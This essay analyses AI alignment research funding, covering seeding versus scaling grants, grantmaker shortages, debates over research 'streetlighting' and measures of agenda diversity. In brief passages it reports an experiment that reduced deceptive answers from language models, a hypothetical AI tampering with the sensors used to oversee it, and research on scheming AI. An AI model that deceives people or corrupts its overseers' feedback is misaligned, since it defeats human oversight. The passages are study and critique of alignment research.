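The best-known result so far comes from the first idea on the list, learning from how human brains produce cooperative behavior. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues trained language models to represent themselves and others in more similar ways. They then gave the models a scenario in which someone who wanted to steal one of two objects asked which room to go to. Answers that pointed to the cheaper object counted as deceptive. The share of deceptive answers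 fell from 74 to 17 percent in one model, and from 100 percent to 9 and 3 percent in two larger ones.

This shows that a small team can turn a neglected idea into an experiment with a clear result. But the scenario was simple and resembled the training examples, so the result is weak evidence about a capable model that is trying to hide its goals. One promising experiment is also not enough to judge whether 1 percent is a reasonable estimate for the average neglected approach.

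Seeding can also pay for research that AI companies are unlikely to do. Resolution believes that most safety research at these companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. It also expects that if its research shows that alignment is very hard, it will be easier to say so from outside a company. Researchers outside AI companies may still receive money from them, however. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Because the project has many other backers, OpenAI probably has less influence over the grantees than it would as their only funder.

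### A choice with $12 million

Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A funder with that amount could choose between two plans. The scaling-up plan gives $6 million to each of two established agendas. The seeding plan gives $250,000 to each of 24 new agendas, and a year later gives $3 million to each of the two with the best early results.

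The numbers that follow are invented. Each established agenda adds 4 percentage points to the field's chance of success, so the scaling-up plan adds 8 points. Each new agenda has a one-in-eight chance of being good. A good one adds 10 points if it gets the $3 million, and the rest add nothing. After the first year, the funder classifies every new agenda as promising or unpromising, and is right with probability a, whether the agenda is good or bad. It then picks two of the promising ones at random. The chance that a promising agenda really is good is

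(1/8)a / [(1/8)a + (7/8)(1 − a)] = a/(7 − 6a)

In the table, if fewer than two agendas look promising, the funder fills the remaining places from the other agendas.

| How often early results are right | Chance that a chosen agenda is good | Points added by seeding | Points added by scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 13% | 2.5 | 8 |
| 70% | 25% | 5.0 | 8 |
| 80% | 36% | 7.3 | 8 |
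| 90% | 55% | 11.0 | 8 |
| 100% | 89% | 17.8 | 8 |

The seeding plan is better only if early results are right more than about 82 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy, nearly two thirds of the chosen agendas would be bad, because there are about seven bad agendas for every good one and a fifth of the bad ones look promising.

Funders probably can't judge alignment agendas this accurately after a year. Open Philanthropy roughly reversed its decision on MIRI's budget about a year after making it, and couldn't judge the 2015 FLI projects with confidence after 18 months. Sparse autoencoders also had encouraging early results. These cases don't give a value for a, but they suggest that a funder shouldn't assume it is above 80 percent.

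Other assumptions could favor either plan. The seed projects may be useful in themselves, because they train leads and produce results that others can use. If each adds 0.1 points whether or not it gets more money, the accuracy needed falls from 82 to 73 percent. But if waiting a year makes the later grants 20 percent less valuable, because there is less time left to use the results, the accuracy needed rises to about 88 percent.

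Seeding also needs 24 new leads, while scaling up uses leads who are already in place. After a year, 22 of the new leads have to find other support. A funder that counted agendas during the trial would find 24 new ones, but only two might remain the following year.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders. The program works in similar stages but with larger sums. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organization, and eventually $20 million to more than $200 million. They can apply for the next stage after as little as three months, which reduces the delay. Coefficient Giving doesn't have to choose a fixed number of winners, so it can stop funding a weak group altogether.

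### The people who assess and run projects

The example leaves out the time it takes to evaluate the agendas. Open Philanthropy spent 100 hours evaluating MIRI in 2016. At that rate, evaluating 24 agendas takes 2,400 hours and evaluating two takes 200. If an hour costs $100, the difference is $220,000, less than 2 percent of the budget.

The extra 2,200 hours that the seeding plan requires matter much more if the funder has plenty of money but few people to assess grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, a grantmaker could move another $33 million in those hours. If this money did as much good per dollar as the scaling-up plan, it would add 22 points, more than the seeding plan adds even when early results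 are always right.

When early results are right 90 percent of the time, the seeding plan is better by 3 points, which at the same rate is worth about 300 hours of a grantmaker's time. It stays better only if the funder can evaluate each new agenda in about 21 hours or less. Those hours must also cover rejecting other applicants, and the Alignment Project had more than 13 applications for every grant.

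Several funders believe they are short of staff rather than money. Coefficient Giving calls staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact". According to its recruitment post, it had to close a call for proposals so staff could identify gaps in the field and look for founders to fill them, work that takes far more staff time per dollar. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Astral Codex Ten, which funds projects on many subjects besides AI, turned down some of its 654 applicants partly because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

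Coefficient Giving's spending in this area will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the number of researchers probably grew by around half. Its spending per researcher will therefore have roughly quadrupled, although some of this money goes to security, training and computing power.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that SFF hires temporary grant evaluators who move millions of dollars within a month or two. If this works, he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed so many more grantmakers. The Coefficient Giving employee replied that such organizations might want money from other funders, might have uses for more money that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, or might be waiting for staff to review them. The employee also said that SFF mostly responds to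 applications, which is quicker than finding founders for projects that don't exist yet.

Both could be right, because a funder can quickly give more to a well-known organization but has to spend much longer finding and checking a new one. SFF's method also has drawbacks. Its 2026 round had delays, complaints from evaluators, and some applications that evaluators recommended but SFF did not pass on for funding.

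The LTFF's departing head doubts that a shortage of evaluation hours is the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. The head thinks it matters more to notice important ideas that others have underrated, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability. If so, hiring more grantmakers would speed up decisions but might not make them more accurate, and the example shows how much accuracy matters for new agendas.

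Organizations also lack people to run projects once they have the money. Kairos and Constellation, which run training programs for the field, report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a manager or program organizer may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who are qualified. They estimate that a few hundred people work in such roles, compared with a few thousand researchers. They were advertising a program to train such people, so they have a stake in the claim, as Coefficient Giving does when it recruits grantmakers.

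A shortage of staff pushes funders toward established agendas even when new ones would be better. Resolution's $160 million took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Giving out the same amount in $250,000 grants, at 20 hours per grant, would take 12,800 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. A low β could therefore partly reflect how few people can assess new agendas, rather than how few good ones there are.

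Funders can partly avoid this by letting others decide. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants, and Resolution has a small budget for supporting outside research. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career-change program to BlueDot. These arrangements add evaluators without one funder having to hire them all, and evaluators who decide separately are less likely to all reject the same good agenda.

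## The dispute over whether growth brought new ideas, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024 the field had far more researchers and money than a few years earlier, but some researchers doubted that this growth had produced many new ideas. John Wentworth, whose own agenda is natural abstractions, made the best-known case in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post from that December. He had hoped that alignment would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster, but he now thought that a paradigm of sorts had formed around the wrong problems, because most researchers chose problems they could make progress on rather than ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

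### Why easy problems might win

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a place in a training program or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that he is producing something, though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

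Selection can have a large effect even if newcomers divide themselves evenly. Suppose that 50 people a year start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and that 80 percent of those on the hard problem give up each year, compared with 20 percent on the easy one. The two groups level off at 50/0.8, or about 63 people, and 50/0.2, or 250. Four fifths of the field then works on the easy problem. Wentworth acknowledges that this model doesn't show that the easy problem is the wrong one. He relies on earlier essays by himself and Nate Soares for that claim.

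Wentworth thinks AI companies select in a similar way. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI meets two safety researchers. One believes racing is incompatible with safety, and the other has a view that could be stretched to justify racing. The executive adopts the second view, and the company's version of it becomes more favorable to racing over time.

He also describes a psychological cause, which he calls flinching away. A third newcomer, Carol, realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide problems and corrupt the feedback used in training. She briefly wonders whether people could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, for example by reasoning that her work will help align near-term systems, which can then solve the hard part.

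Some junior researchers recognized the incentives. One wrote in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that newcomers chase papers for longer than they should, and that short grants had delayed the commenter's own decision to stop. Others pointed out that people in Alice's position rarely publish their failures, so newcomers mostly hear about problems where someone succeeded.

### Recruiting physicists

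Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of this. He believed that most newcomers came through effective altruism clubs at universities, and that typical science undergraduates don't know enough to start on the hard problems. He wanted the field to recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to let them form a mostly separate community. His example was ILIAD, an alignment theory conference where many participants seemed to be making progress on the hard problems. He later explained that he valued physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, and people often start on a hard problem by borrowing a tool from a similar one.

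His account of recruitment was at least partly wrong. According to figures in the comments, only about 20 percent of participants in the previous four or so MATS programs were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites as a source of applicants. The figures cover only MATS, and some applicants who came through a course may have first heard of alignment at a student club, but they are evidence against the idea that the field is made up mostly of club members.

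One commenter, a physics doctoral student who worried about AI, was close to the kind of person Wentworth wanted. The student had no research idea, knew of no way into the field except MATS, and feared ending up on streetlight research there. In reply, some people recommended MATS as a way to meet and argue with people who held different views. Another warned that the program would use up the student's energy and surround them with people doing the wrong kind of work. A defender of MATS accepted part of this criticism and wanted some participants to have one or two years of unconditional funding, so they could explore without soon having to write another grant application.

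Separating the newcomers could bring in different ideas, but a second community can also concentrate on its own favorite ideas. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but thought blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research were silly.

### Whether new directions come from old ones

Other critics thought Wentworth had misunderstood how fields advance. One replied that new directions often emerge while researchers iterate on old ones, by proposing a solution, testing it and revising the theory behind it. This critic agreed that the field also needs entirely new approaches, but thought the field's best ones had mostly come from borrowing ideas from subjects like economics and evolutionary biology. Interpretability supports the point about iteration, since both natural language autoencoders and the pragmatic approach of Nanda and colleagues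 grew out of older work in the same agenda.

The researcher Leo Gao compared Wentworth's argument to earlier dismissals of neural networks. For years, specialists in language and vision dismissed the networks as shallow pattern matching that missed the essence of intelligence, but the networks turned out to be major progress toward it. Work can therefore lead to solving a hard problem without seeming to address it. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but that a few people do good work anyway.

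Wentworth answered that even the most popular work in alignment was poor. He proposed judging a result by whether it will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and changed several other things in the process. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI generally, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how models improve with scale. He thought interpretability might be in a similar position. Wentworth largely agreed, and said interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

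This is a large concession, because interpretability is one of the agendas that grew most. Wentworth's remaining complaint is narrower and concerns the rest of the experimental work and the time available. If a growing agenda is progressing toward the core problems but too slowly, the field might do better to speed it up than to start other agendas.

The advice to work on the hard problems also assumes that researchers know which problems those are. One reviewer noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth cited were all different, and that Paul Christiano had published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, so most theorists must be wrong about something important. The reviewer guessed that persisting with a doomed approach had historically done as much harm as streetlighting. In the selection example, some of the 80 percent who give up on the hard problem each year are right to.

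### Who works directly on superintelligence

*PSA*, a short 2026 post by two AI safety researchers, made a related complaint, arguing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The two had met someone who assumed that much of the field did. Neither of them worked on it, and they took no position on whether more people should.

They made an informal list from memory and ended it with question marks. It included Christiano's former organization, the Alignment Research Center, which was pursuing one of his ideas, and probably Sequent, which had been public for only a day. It also included DeepMind's work on agent foundations, some of its work on debate, and scattered academics and independent researchers. They counted AI control, capability tests, demonstrations of risk and most studies of misalignment as indirect, and treated efforts to make current models behave well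 as possibly helpful.

The list has about as many lines of work as the whole field had between 2015 and 2020. If it is taken at face value, β for direct work is close to zero, and nearly all the growth in agendas was in indirect work. That conclusion depends entirely on where the two researchers drew the boundary between direct and indirect work. They later wrote that they had no strong opinion about exactly where it should be, and that their original title had been unnecessarily provocative.

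One reader estimated in a long reply that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, which would be a large minority of the roughly 750 researchers that McAleese's growth rate implies for 2026. The estimate included scalable oversight, interpretability and research on how training generalizes, because these were likely to remain useful as AI improved. Other readers suggested more groups, including AE Studio, MIRI and teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

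Readers also found the line between what counted and what didn't inconsistent. Debate produces a training signal, but getting from that signal to an aligned model requires further assumptions, and debate is not meant to work at every level of capability. If debate counts, it is hard to see why similar experimental work doesn't. One reader distinguished methods that would work for an AI of any capability from methods that need to work only for the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. Far more current research could contribute to the second, easier goal.

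Much of the disagreement again depends on how well evidence from today's models applies to much more capable ones. Supporters of experiments cited technologies that came before the theories explaining them. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines preceded thermodynamics by about a century. Others cited general relativity, which Einstein developed mostly from abstract principles. The examples on both sides are selective, but one reader made the relevant point that theory makes a first attempt more likely to succeed, whereas trial and error requires people to survive their mistakes. Someone who expects no second chance with superintelligence therefore has reason to count only a few agendas as serious attempts, however many experimental ones the field adds.

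### What newcomers train on

For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet, so the themes together suggest which areas the field expects its next researchers to need. This method uses what mentors offer to supervise instead of asking people what they consider important.

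Shares calculated this way can mislead. According to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal's program covers governance and biosecurity as well as technical safety, so a theme can have a small share of all projects but a large share of the technical ones. Public lists also show what mentors offered, not how many people joined each project or what they achieved. Some projects have several themes. One on SPAR's spring 2026 list, which aims to detect and stop harmful plans inside a model before it acts, is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

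The four programs' opinions are also not independent. Of the 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 had done more than one fellowship. Thirteen had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. If all four programs favor the same theme, it may be partly because the same people pass through them and learn the same preferences.

Even a large imbalance among newcomers takes some years to change the field. Suppose that a theme has 25 percent of current researchers but 40 percent of newcomers, that headcount grows by 21 percent a year, and that nobody leaves or switches. After t years, the theme's share in percent is

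40 − 15/1.21^t

It reaches about 28 percent after one year and 34 percent after five. Funders therefore have some time to correct an imbalance, but they would be wrong to take comfort from the current mix of researchers. If most new agendas come from people who have spent years in an older one, the mix of fellowships in 2026 also affects which kinds of agendas the field can start around 2030.

### A field apart from universities

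Newcomers may also crowd into the same research areas because the people who train, fund and review them know one another. In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argued that researchers had built their own system of training, funding and publishing, largely outside universities. Many funders have ties to effective altruism, and many researchers live and work in the same few places around London and San Francisco. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argued that this encourages research to cluster in a few areas.

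Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Counting these rediscoveries as new agendas overstates the number of new ideas. Dan Hendrycks attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, the dozens of decisions to work on it reflect far fewer independent judgments.

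Transformer also describes a paper comparing research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that concerned researchers may read too much into a system's behavior, especially when a small group of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter evidence for it.

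Researchers defend the arrangement mainly for its speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked and increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, far more than any university could afford, and developers closely restrict access to the resulting models.

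The argument from access is weaker than it looks, because some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access to models than academics. Companies also impose restrictions. A former OpenAI employee said that an internal review dealt mostly with how a paper would look, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. The argument from speed is stronger, but it mainly supports publishing before review. A group could post its results immediately and still ask someone outside its circle to criticize them.

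Moving research into universities would not necessarily spread it across more agendas. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisors and funders needed people to fund. Academics can still bring methods that the field lacks, as the economists in the Alignment Project may do, but only if funders don't mainly reward them for joining work that is already popular.

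### Counting independent ideas

Wentworth, Transformer and the two researchers behind *PSA* define the problem differently, but all of them suggest that a longer list of agendas can conceal a lack of variety. A standard measure of concentration makes part of this claim precise. If agenda i has a share p_i of the field's researchers, the effective number of agendas is

E = 1/(p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N²)

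Ten agendas of equal size give E = 10. If nearly all researchers work on one agenda, E is close to 1, however many other agendas there are.

In the earlier example, the field grows from 60 people on 6 equal agendas to 600 people on 19, so the nominal β is 0.5. If one popular agenda has 300 of the 600 people and the other 18 have about 17 each, the sum of squared shares is 0.25 + 18 × (1/36)² ≈ 0.264, and E is about 3.8. The number of agendas has roughly tripled, but the effective number has fallen from 6 to about 3.8, and an exponent based on it would be −0.2.

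Crowding lowers the chance of success only modestly in the earlier model, where each agenda is 0.8 times as promising as the one before. The best division of 600 people among 19 agendas has an effective number of about 16.5 agendas and a 39 percent chance of success. With half the field on the best agenda, the chance is still 33 percent. The people on that agenda waste much of their effort, but the other 18 agendas have enough people to be worth testing. Crowding does most harm when it leaves the smaller agendas with too few people to function.

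E also depends on how one labels the work. Suppose ten fellowship projects are all about interpretability and each also has its own second theme. They form one agenda if sorted by the shared label and ten if sorted by the second theme. Counting every label equally gives interpretability half of the total and each other theme a twentieth, so E is about 3.6. Anyone computing an effective number from fellowship data would have to choose how to count the labels before looking at the result.

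More importantly, E treats differently named agendas as unrelated, which is exactly what the critics dispute. To allow for overlap, give each pair of agendas a score s_ij between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, for the same idea under two names. The effective number becomes 1 divided by the sum of p_i p_j s_ij over all pairs, including each agenda paired with itself. With N agendas of equal size and the same overlap s between any two, this simplifies to

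E = N/(1 + (N − 1)s)

| Agendas on the list | No overlap | Overlap of 0.1 | Overlap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 19 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 3.3 |

With an overlap of 0.3, a field that goes from 6 to 60 agendas gains less than one effective agenda. If headcount also grew tenfold, the nominal β would be 1, but the exponent for effective agendas would be only 0.13. Even with an overlap of 0.1, that exponent would be only 0.34. The critics could therefore be right even if the lists aren't exaggerated, as long as the agendas share a moderate amount of thinking.

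Nobody has measured the overlap between real alignment agendas, so the table can't show that the critics are right. One could estimate the overlap by asking researchers from several agendas which findings would make each agenda fail, then counting the findings each pair shares. The estimates would probably differ depending on who was asked. Wentworth might rate two experimental agendas as nearly identical because both depend on current models, while the people working on them might see little resemblance.

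The table shows that new agendas help most when they differ from the existing ones. In the field with 60 agendas and an overlap of 0.3, adding more agendas of the same kind could never raise the effective number of agendas above 3.3. Moving a tenth of the researchers to one agenda that had nothing in common with the others would raise it to 3.8.
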